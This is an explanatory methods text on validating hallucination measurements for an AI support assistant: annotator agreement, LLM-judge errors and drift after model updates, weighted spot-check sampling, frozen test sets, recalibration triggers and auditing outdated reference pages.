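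Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labelled 660 summaries by ten models. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two annotators. Alpha was 0.75 for the clear cases (sound and unwanted), but 0.58 when the labels were sorted into three groups: sound or benign, questionable, and unwanted.

The results depended heavily on how borderline cases were counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hallucination rate was 49% when only unwanted hallucinations counted and 84% when benign and questionable ones counted too, which moved it from fourth place to joint seventh. These rates are high partly because the researchers chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed. The models are also now old.

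Ambiguity caused only part of the disagreement. When the annotators worked alone, agreement was sometimes as low as zero, but it rose greatly after they discussed their labels. The researchers conclude that even experienced people overlook hallucinations. Because discussion can also make people give way to a confident colleague, the researchers encouraged annotators to keep any label they were sure of.

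Seo and colleagues sorted their 159 ambiguous items by cause. In 38%, the document was incomplete or only implied the answer, and in 30% the wording had several meanings. Another 20% depended on outside knowledge, such as whether a reader knows that "Red Devils" means Manchester United. Rounding caused 10%, as when a document gives 1000.3 and the statement gives 1000. Labels from o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two strong models of the time, matched on 85% of the clear items but only 69% of the ambiguous ones.

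Reviewers can change their standards as they grade. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) observed nine people grading a language model's output, usually lists of the names and things mentioned in tweets. Five of them added criteria or reinterpreted existing ones as they saw more examples, which the paper calls *criteria drift*. For instance, two participants at first failed any list containing something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to pass lists that were mostly proper nouns. One of them also twice gave a bad grade to output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

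The study was small and did not concern hallucinations, but the same thing could happen in the warranty test. If the page promises repairs in "five to eight working days", a reviewer might reject "about a week" on Monday but accept it by Friday, after reading fifty similar answers. The label would depend on where the answer came in the queue. A pilot round can expose such cases early, so that the tester can write a rule for them and have reviewers relabel the pilot answers.

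### Reviewers who check against the wrong page

Suppose two careful reviewers check 200 of the support assistant's answers against the company's web pages and label them. Ten answers promise free return shipping, which the pages contradict, and 30 repeat the outdated 24-month warranty. The other 160 are supported and true. Both reviewers and the judge flag the ten shipping answers and pass the rest.

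The reviewers and the judge agree perfectly, with a κ of 1, and the hallucination rate is 5%, or 10 of the 200 answers. That rate is correct as a measure of groundedness, but 40 of the answers, or 20%, are false. No correction formula can recover the 30 false answers that were missed, because the human labels don't flag them. If the company reports the result as factual accuracy, 30 of the labels are wrong, even though both reviewers and the judge agreed on them.

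Valjakka and colleagues conclude that agreement among people who judge groundedness does not show that their labels measure factual correctness.

Most published human evaluations have this limit. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucinations from papers published between 2019 and 2024. Only seven papers checked the output against outside knowledge. In eleven others, the reviewers could not tell what the annotators had checked it against. Checking against the source is normal for summaries, but the results should then be described as groundedness.

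The papers also left out much of what a reader would need to judge the labels:

- 27 evaluations gave no agreement score.
- 18 gave no annotation guidelines, and only six gave examples.
- 12 did not identify the kind of people who did the labelling.
- Only 22 described any quality check, such as a pilot or annotator training.

One set of guidelines defined an answer free of hallucinations as having "no stuff that is not factual".

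Of the evaluations that reported agreement, 20 had high scores, 15 medium and only two low. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that researchers with low scores often left them out. If so, published scores make human labels look more consistent than they are. They argue that low agreement can result from a hard or subjective task, and that journals and conferences should not reject a paper for low agreement if the researchers checked the quality of the work. Their own review has a similar weakness, because each paper had only one reader and nobody measured agreement, although two of the reviewers later rechecked all the entries.

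### The case for relying less on people

If trained people are often wrong, a good automatic judge might label better than they do. Schmidtová and colleagues found that one hallucination paper used judges as an alternative to people in 2023, and 40 did in 2024.

The strongest evidence that human labels can be wrong comes from cases where a judge contradicted people and turned out to be right. When the model disagreed with the original human label, Seo and colleagues sided with the model in 117 cases and with the human label in 68, excluding ambiguous items. The AI-assisted review of FrontierMath also found many errors that specialists had missed.

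OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) makes a similar argument for the automatic grader behind its hallucination figures. The grader had web access and checked for factual errors in answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT use. People independently assessed the claims it extracted, and their judgements matched the grader's on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more factual errors than people did. On this basis, OpenAI used the grader to report that gpt-5-thinking had a 65% lower hallucination rate than its predecessor, o3.

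An automatic judge can also agree with human annotators as often as they agree with each other. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students and gpt-5-nano, a small model, labelled the same 200 claims as true or false. The students agreed with each other on 73.0% of the claims, while the model agreed with one student on 76.5% and with the other on 77.0%. The paper concludes that the model performs as well as an individual annotator.

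These results give good reason to doubt a single person's label, but they do not show that a judge can replace people. Seo and colleagues and OpenAI examined only the answers on which the judge and the human disagreed. Suppose a judge and a reviewer agree on 90 of 100 answers, and an expert finds the judge right on 6 of the other 10. The judge now agrees with 96% of the corrected labels, but nobody has checked the 90 answers on which the judge and the reviewer could both be wrong. Correcting labels only where the judge disagrees with them can raise its measured accuracy but never lower it.

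The people who settled the disagreements in the study by Seo and colleagues may also have favoured the model. Before deciding whether the model was right, they read its reasoning, which three judges had already approved. A persuasive explanation could have influenced them. They also found 159 ambiguous items, more than the 117 in which the model was clearly right.

OpenAI's 75% agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of claims people marked as false. If they marked 10% as false, a grader that passed every claim would have agreed with them 90% of the time. The card does not report how often two people agreed, how many disagreements OpenAI inspected, or whether the inspectors knew which verdict came from the grader. People assessed only the claims the grader had extracted, so they could not find errors in claims it had missed.

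Chen and colleagues (not the Chen who led the comparison of correction methods) showed that testing a judge against another judge's labels can inflate its score. They had a language model label the TRIVIA+ answers, and it matched the final human labels on 74.9% of them. They then used its labels to test a second judge with almost the same prompt plus three examples. The second judge scored 93.0% against the first judge's labels but only 73.8% against the human ones, because the two judges made many of the same mistakes and these counted as correct in the first comparison.

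An automatic judge is therefore useful for flagging human labels that may be wrong. Someone still has to check the flagged labels against evidence, along with some of the labels the judge did not flag.

### How to get more reliable labels

If a test is meant to measure factual correctness, reviewers need evidence from outside the reference corpus. To check the warranty terms, they could ask the employee who sets them, since a web search might only return copies of the outdated page. Reviewers should record which source they used to judge each claim, so that others can check it. Valjakka and colleagues let their annotators consult outside sources but did not log how often the annotators did so, so they could not tell how often the answer key had been insufficient.

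Reviewers need to understand the subject of the material they label. In a pilot by Bao and colleagues, specialists in hallucination detection struggled with European sports terms, so the researchers dropped those samples. A company can't leave out questions its customers ask, so it needs reviewers who understand them.

Two people should label each answer without seeing each other's label or the judge's verdict. A third person, the adjudicator, then settles their disagreements by looking at the evidence. In the example with 1,000 answers, the adjudicator would examine the 30 that only one reviewer flagged. If nearly all 30 were sound, the true hallucination rate would be close to 0.5%. If nearly all were hallucinated, the reviewers must often miss hallucinations, and they probably missed more among the 965 answers that both passed. The adjudicator should therefore also check a random sample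 of the answers on which the reviewers agreed.

Voting is an alternative when no adjudicator is available. For the first part of TRIVIA+, two annotators labelled each sample. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, and if fewer than three of the four agreed, another two did. This concentrates effort on difficult cases, but it doesn't catch errors that the first two annotators both made. On yes-or-no items, a majority of three people who are each right 77% of the time would be right only 87% of the time, even if their mistakes were independent.

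Reviewers also need an "undecidable" label, for answers that the evidence cannot settle or that have more than one reasonable reading. Suppose they label 30 of 1,000 answers as hallucinated, 920 as sound and 50 as undecidable. The company can then report a range for the hallucination rate, from 3% if none of the undecidable answers are counted as hallucinated to 8% if all of them are. If reviewers had to choose between "hallucinated" and "sound" for every answer, the company would have a single rate that looked more certain than it was.

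Reviewers can end up using the "undecidable" label for anything difficult, so they should give a reason each time they use it. Testers should also not simply discard the undecidable answers. When Seo and colleagues removed ambiguous items and corrected wrong labels, the scores of all nine models rose by 8 to 13 points. The cleaner set is better for comparing models, but an assistant in everyday use will still get ambiguous questions.

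### Estimating mistakes without a perfect standard

Statistical models can estimate how accurate annotators are when nobody knows the true labels. The simplest version needs three raters. If raters 1 and 2 are right with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and make independent mistakes on yes-or-no items, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Three raters form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies. Writing *A*₁₂ for the agreement between raters 1 and 2, and likewise for the other pairs, the solution for rater 1 is:

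(2*p*₁ − 1)² = (2*A*₁₂ − 1)(2*A*₁₃ − 1) ÷ (2*A*₂₃ − 1)

The two students, for example, agreed with each other 73.0% of the time and with gpt-5-nano 76.5% and 77.0% of the time. If the assumptions hold, these rates imply that each student was right about 84% of the time and the model about 89%, which would support the case for the model.

The calculation assumes that every claim has one right label and that each rater is equally accurate on true and false claims. It also assumes that raters do better than chance, because accuracies of 16%, 16% and 11% would produce the same agreement rates. Above all, it assumes that their mistakes are independent. If some claims were hard for everyone, or all three raters relied on the same source, shared mistakes would make them agree more often and the method would overestimate their accuracy.

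The 1979 *Dawid–Skene model* extends this idea to many raters and labels. It can start by treating the majority vote as correct and estimating how often each annotator gives each label when a different label is correct. It then recalculates each item's probable label, giving more weight to annotators who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Chen and colleagues used the model to identify and remove several weak annotators, then had three of the remaining annotators label each sample in the rest of TRIVIA+.

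The model allows an annotator's accuracy to differ between labels. In its basic form, it still assumes that each item has one right label, that annotators make mistakes independently, and that each annotator's error rates are the same on easy and hard items with the same true label. The last two assumptions are less plausible for long documents, because all annotators are more likely to miss a supporting sentence that is hard to find.

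Neither method can detect a faulty source. If three reviewers agree on everything because they all checked the claims against the same outdated page, the three-rater formula gives each of them 100% accuracy.

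## How to run human spot-checks over time

Even accurate labels go out of date because of drift. What drift does to the score depends on what has changed.

| What changes | Example | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's model or prompt | The provider replaces the model behind the judge. | The judge's sensitivity and specificity |
| The assistant | The company switches to a model that writes longer answers. | The hallucination rate, and often the judge's sensitivity and specificity, because new mistakes may be harder to spot and a new style may cause false flags |
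| Customers' questions | A new billing system prompts many questions about invoices. | The hallucination rate and the judge's average sensitivity and specificity |
| The corpus | Somebody corrects the warranty page. | Which answers count as grounded, so old labels on warranty answers no longer apply |
| The facts | The company cuts the warranty but leaves the page alone. | Only the share of grounded claims that are true |

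A change in customers' questions is easy to overlook. Suppose the judge passes 98% of sound answers about warranties and 90% of those about invoices. If sound answers are split evenly between the two topics, its specificity is 94%. If the share about invoices rises to four-fifths, specificity falls to 91.6%. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, include cases like this in "judge drift", where an unchanged judge agrees less with people because the material has changed.

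### Judges that changed after an update

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs, each made up of an older and a newer version from the same developer.

| Update | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
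| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its average fall by 133 points even if its pupils wrote just as well as before.

A new version of a judge can be stricter or more lenient than the old one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared judges of machine-learning research proposals and found that GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, while Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. It wrote a specific explanation for each one, so someone who read only the explanations would not have noticed the problem. No formula can correct such scores. The equivalent for yes-or-no verdicts is a judge with Youden's *J* near 0. Mistral-Small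 3.2 could still tell good code reviews from bad ones, so a tester has to check an updated judge on the material it will score.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) provides evidence closer to hallucination testing than the essays and research proposals do. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash both rated the accuracy of about 1,500 summaries. The newer model's average rating was only 0.03 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two models disagreed on 16% of the summaries. The average can therefore stay almost the same while many individual ratings change. Giving the older model a stricter prompt lowered its average by 0.10 and changed 34% of its ratings.

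Updating a judge may require new labels even if the update doesn't make the judge any better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested four successive MiniMax models on three sets of paired answers with human preferences in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. Accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 percentage points from one model to the next, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

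### Why reviewing only flagged answers fails

Reviewing flagged answers finds more hallucinations per answer reviewed, but it can't find the ones the judge missed. In the example with 10,000 answers, 160 of the 650 flagged answers are hallucinated, compared with 40 of the 9,350 that the judge passed. Reviewing all 650 would reveal the 490 false alarms but none of the 40 misses.

Reviewing only the answers the judge flags could also hide a decline in the judge's sensitivity. Suppose an update lowers that sensitivity from 80% to 40%. Out of 200 real hallucinations, the judge now flags 80 instead of 160, so reviewers confirm half as many as before. The company would conclude that its assistant had improved, although the assistant hallucinates as often as it did before.

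Reviewers must therefore check passed answers too, and they need to check a lot of them. Only 0.43% of the passed answers are hallucinated, so the chance that *n* random checks find none is:

(1 − 0.0043)ⁿ

For 200 checks this is about 42%. The company would need about 700 checks for a 95% chance of finding even one.

A clean result also leaves room for a surprising number of errors. If reviewers find no errors in *n* checks, the upper 95% bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately:

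*p* = 3 ÷ *n*

If 200 spot-checks of passed answers find no hallucinations, up to 1.5% of the passed answers could still be hallucinated, which is 140 of the 9,350. At that upper limit, the judge would have caught only 160 of 300 hallucinations, a sensitivity of 53%.

### Drawing and weighting the sample

A good sample combines random checks of all answers with extra checks where errors are likely. Suppose the company can afford to check 1,000 answers. It draws 750 at random from all 10,000, which gives it about 50 flagged answers and 700 passed ones, and then adds 250 more flagged answers at random. Flagged answers are now heavily overrepresented, so each group needs a *sampling weight*:

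weight = answers in the group ÷ answers checked in the group

With average luck, the reviewers would find the following.

| Group | Answers | Checked | Weight | Hallucinations found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 650 | 300 | 2.17 | 74 | 160 |
| Passed | 9,350 | 700 | 13.36 | 3 | 40 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | | 77 | 200 |

The weighted estimate is 200 in 10,000, or 2%, which matches the true rate. Without weights, the company would report 7.7%. It would also put the judge's sensitivity at 74 out of 77, or 96%, when it is 80%.

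The extra flagged answers narrow the estimate's 95% interval to about ±0.6 percentage points, compared with ±0.9 for 1,000 answers drawn entirely at random. The estimate of sensitivity is much less certain because it depends on the three hallucinations among the passed answers. If the sample had happened to include one instead of three, the estimate would have been 92%, and with five it would have been 71%.

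The company can add more checks on risky topics in the same way. Some answers can then enter the sample by two routes, so each answer's weight has to be 1 divided by its chance of being selected by at least one of them. Suppose a flagged answer has a 46% chance of selection, and the company also checks a random 20% of all warranty answers. A flagged warranty answer has a 0.54 × 0.80 = 43% chance of not being selected in either draw, so its chance of selection is 57% and its weight is 1.76.

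Reviewers should also read answers that customers have complained about, but leave those answers out of the calculation. Nobody knows how likely a customer is to notice and report a hallucination, so these answers can't be weighted correctly.

### One round, step by step

1. **Write down the criterion.** For groundedness, it might be "Pass a claim if the supplied pages support it, even if you believe it is false." Add a rule for each type of borderline case that earlier rounds revealed.
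2. **Draw the sample and save the evidence.** Keep each answer together with the passages that the judge received, since the pages may change before a reviewer opens them.
3. **Hide the judge's verdict and explanation.** Shuffle flagged and passed answers together, because a batch marked "flagged" gives the verdict away.
4. **Label the answers.** Two people work separately and an adjudicator settles their disagreements.
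5. **Compare the labels with the verdicts.** Apply the weights and calculate sensitivity and specificity, separately for important topics if there are enough labels.
6. **Correct the score.** Report the raw rate, the corrected rate and its confidence interval. The correction formulas need the sampling weights too.
7. **Record every version.** This includes the judge's model and prompt, the assistant, the pages, the written criterion and the software that reads the verdicts.
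8. **Check the results against the triggers for recalibration.** The company should have set these before the round began, so that nobody can choose a convenient limit after seeing the score.

Hiding the verdict matters because reviewers may defer to the judge. Suppose reviewers who would otherwise label every answer correctly accept half of the judge's mistakes when they can see its verdict. They would accept 245 of the 490 false alarms and overlook 20 of the 40 misses. Because the labels would then contain half of the judge's errors, the measured hallucination rate would be about 4.3% instead of 2%, and the judge's sensitivity would appear to be 95% instead of 80%.

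Seeing the judge's verdict can still help a reviewer notice a sentence they missed. The company can have reviewers submit a label first, then show them the verdict and let them record a second label with a reason. It can use the first labels to measure how well reviewers agree with the judge before seeing its verdict, and the adjudicator can use the second ones.

Poor records can make a result impossible to interpret. Yang and colleagues, who tested the MiniMax models, also had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points. However, their software counted any unreadable first reply as a vote for answer A. It didn't save the replies or record which ones were unreadable, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

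A model's name may not be enough to identify it. Sunkavalli notes that several providers' model names are aliases, so the model behind them can change. A simple precaution is to list the provider's identifier and the access date for each closed-source judge and treat the resulting ranking as a snapshot of that time, as *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) does.

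The company should also record which labels it used to tune the judge's prompt, so that nobody reuses them to evaluate the tuned judge. Arawjo observes that systems for building judges rarely separate the labels used for tuning from those used for evaluation.

### Frozen items and fresh samples

When the flagged rate jumps, the company needs to know whether the assistant or the judge has changed. A *frozen set* of old answers, stored with their human labels and the page text the reviewers used, can help. The current judge rescores this set at regular intervals. Changes to the assistant or the website cannot affect these items, so a lasting change in the verdicts must come from the judge.

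Li tested this idea on simulated streams of 1,200 answers in which the judge changed after the 300th. After every five new answers, the judge rescored one item from a frozen set of 200. The method detected the switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on assistants' answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With only 50 frozen items and one check per 20 answers, it detected the switch in 4 of 60 runs on assistants' answers and 4 of 60 on summaries.

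With too few frozen items, the company can also mistake a change in the judge for a change in the assistant. In another of Li's experiments, the judge suddenly became much harsher. With the smaller frozen set, the monitor wrongly attributed the drop in scores to the assistant in 48 of 60 runs on assistants' answers, because the falling scores set off an alarm before the frozen items did. The monitor never made this error with the larger set.

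A harsher prompt was a more realistic test. On assistants' answers, Li's method correctly identified a change in the judge in 110 of 120 runs when it waited for up to 300 more answers before attributing a change to the assistant. In half of these runs the assistant had also got worse, and in such cases the method reports only the change in the judge. A company that gets this result should therefore recalibrate the judge and then test the assistant again.

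A frozen set can misrepresent how much the judge has changed on current answers. Zhang and Yang scored 48 frozen proposals and a larger pool with each version of a judge. For Gemma, the frozen set suggested a shift of 0.30 standard deviations, but the shift in the pool was only 0.11. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the frozen set understated the change. The two versions disagreed on whether a proposal passed for 12.5% of the frozen set and 33% of the pool.

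Fresh samples are therefore needed too, and comparing them with the frozen sample helps to find the cause of a change. If the judge's verdicts on the frozen answers have changed, the judge has changed. If those verdicts are stable but the judge makes more errors on fresh answers, the answers or questions have probably become harder to judge. If the judge's error rates are stable on both, a higher corrected hallucination rate means that the assistant is hallucinating more, perhaps because customers are asking harder questions.

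The frozen set also becomes outdated. If customers now ask mostly about products that did not exist when the company assembled the set, it can learn little about current answers from stable verdicts. The company can replace a few items each quarter and keep the rest, so that it can still compare consecutive quarters.

### When to recalibrate

*Recalibration* means labelling a fresh sample, estimating the judge's error rates again and, if they have become too high, changing the judge's prompt or model. Some events should trigger it automatically:

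- a new model or prompt for the judge or the assistant;
- a major revision of the company's pages;
- a new topic that makes up more than a set share of questions, such as 10%;
- a change in the frozen verdicts, or in the error rates on fresh answers, that exceeds a set limit.

Relying only on event triggers misses unannounced changes, while a fixed schedule by itself may leave a faulty judge in use for months. Kleinkop and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated stream of 500 turns from online shopping conversations. The fixed schedule rewrote the judge's prompt after 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417 turns, and the alternative did so whenever the average error on recent turns reached a threshold. Rewriting the prompt could restore a judge's accuracy after drift, but no timing was best in every setting. The simulation supplied a human rating for every turn immediately, whereas a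 company has to wait for ratings and pay for them.

Testing for changes too often creates false alarms. If each weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one over a year in which nothing changes is 93% (1 − 0.95⁵²). Li found that a common version of this mistake, repeating an ordinary significance test after each new observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams of assistants' answers in which the judge had not changed.

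The simplest remedy is a stricter limit for each test. With 52 tests a year, a limit of about 0.1% per test keeps the yearly chance of a false alarm near 5%. Li uses a method that works like betting. An imaginary gambler starts with €1 and repeatedly bets that the judge has changed, and the alarm goes off if the gambler's money reaches €20. If the judge never changes, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches €20 is at most 5%, however often the tester checks.

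When the company knows about an update in advance, it should run both judges on the same answers before switching. Waiting is risky, since one of Sunkavalli's twelve judges became unavailable in the middle of the study. Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 calls to the judge:

- If the new judge gives more than half the items the same score, or barely separates good items from bad ones, do not use it.
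- If it ranks the items differently from the old judge, by more than either judge varies between runs, score everything again or keep the old judge.
- If the ranking is stable but more than 10% of items cross the pass mark, recalibrate.

They chose these limits after seeing most of their data, although the test gave sensible results for two later pairs of models.

Checking frozen items takes little work because people have already labelled them. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five updates at least 86% of the time, while the smallest update needed about 100. Yes-or-no verdicts usually require more items because each verdict carries less information than a score out of 1,000. If the judge's specificity fell from 95% to 93%, it would wrongly flag only about four more of the 200 sound answers in a frozen set, which a tester could easily mistake for chance.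 But in the 10,000-answer example, the same fall would raise the Rogan–Gladen estimate from 2% to 4.6%.

Collecting fresh labels takes the most work. If two people each spend three minutes on an answer, a sample of 1,000 takes 100 hours. Spread over a quarter, that is 77 answers and just under eight hours of work a week. One week's sample can reveal only a serious failure, because the judge would have passed about 54 of the 77 answers, and even if people find no errors in those 54, the upper bound on the error rate among passed answers is 5.6%. The company can pool all 13 weeks for a precise estimate, but only if nothing important changed during the quarter. If the judge changed in week 7, the company can use the recorded versions to tell which labels belong to which judge.

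### What organisations report doing

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most detailed published accounts of human spot-checks. It describes how Netflix used LLM judges to check short messages about why it recommends a title. The system produced hundreds of thousands of messages a week, and people checked about 300 of them, including some that the judges had passed at once, some that had passed only after revision and some that the system had dropped. Netflix oversampled newer titles because drift is most likely there.

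At least three people rated each message, and the majority label counted as correct. Netflix then compared the judge with the individual raters, using measures such as the share of bad messages that each one caught. An alert followed if:

judge's score < average rater's score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

If three raters caught 85%, 90% and 95% of the bad messages, the judge would have to catch at least 80%. This minimum falls when raters disagree more, so the judge is not penalized for a difficult sample. But careless raters lower it too. If the three caught 70%, 90% and 100%, a judge that caught only 57% would pass. A company that copies this rule should also set a fixed minimum.

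After an alert, Netflix would revise the judge's instructions, have people review the new version and keep the old one in case of problems. No alert occurred during a five-week test, so this procedure has not been tested in live use. The weekly reviews were still useful because they revealed messages that met every requirement but were confusing. When such a pattern recurred, experts revised the guidelines for both raters and judges.

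Other published examples are smaller and cover a single round. In *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation*, from the job site Indeed, a model classified about 4,000 records and people checked about 100. The Rogan–Gladen correction raised the estimated share from 56.4% to 66.6%, with an interval from 47.9% to 85.3%. Indeed used the result to choose between two projects and, sensibly given the wide interval, did not treat it as precise.

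GLIDE's *Standard annotation budget*, a tutorial for a statistics package, simulates a judge that reports a hallucination rate of 5.5% when the true rate is 10%. Combining 2,200 of the judge's verdicts with 200 human labels gives an estimate of 8.2%, with an interval from 5.4% to 11.1%. The tutorial concludes that 200 labels are all a tester needs. That may be enough at a rate of 10%, but at 2% a random sample of 200 would contain only about four hallucinations.

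Public bodies have so far given less detailed advice. According to Arawjo, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Canadian AI Safety Institute ask testers, in proposed guidelines, to report confidence intervals and reduce the effect of judges' errors. Arawjo adds that such calls often don't recommend particular methods.

### Checking the reference itself

Netflix, Indeed and GLIDE all describe checking an automatic judge against human judgments, but none describes checking the reference material. That check needs different evidence and often different people. If the warranty page is outdated, a reviewer who correctly compares answers with it will still pass "24 months" every time. Only somebody who checks the page against an independent source, such as the employee who sets the warranty, can detect the error.

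The company can start with a random sample of claims that the judge and reviewers agreed were supported. For each claim, somebody finds the supporting sentence on the page and checks it against an independent source. If 288 of 300 claims prove true, the estimated share of supported claims that are true (*a* in the earlier formula) is 96%. Sampling claims instead of pages gives more weight to the pages the assistant uses most. If the outdated warranty page supports 2% of these claims, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one.

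When an answer contradicts the page, the page is sometimes wrong. A reviewer who suspects this should still label the answer ungrounded, but also report the page to whoever is responsible for it.

This audit usually needs fewer repeat checks than the judge does, since one correction fixes every answer that depends on the page. But when the company changes a policy, it should not wait for the next scheduled round. On the day it cuts the warranty to 12 months, somebody should search all its pages for "24 months" and "two years", correct them and confirm that the retriever now returns the new text.
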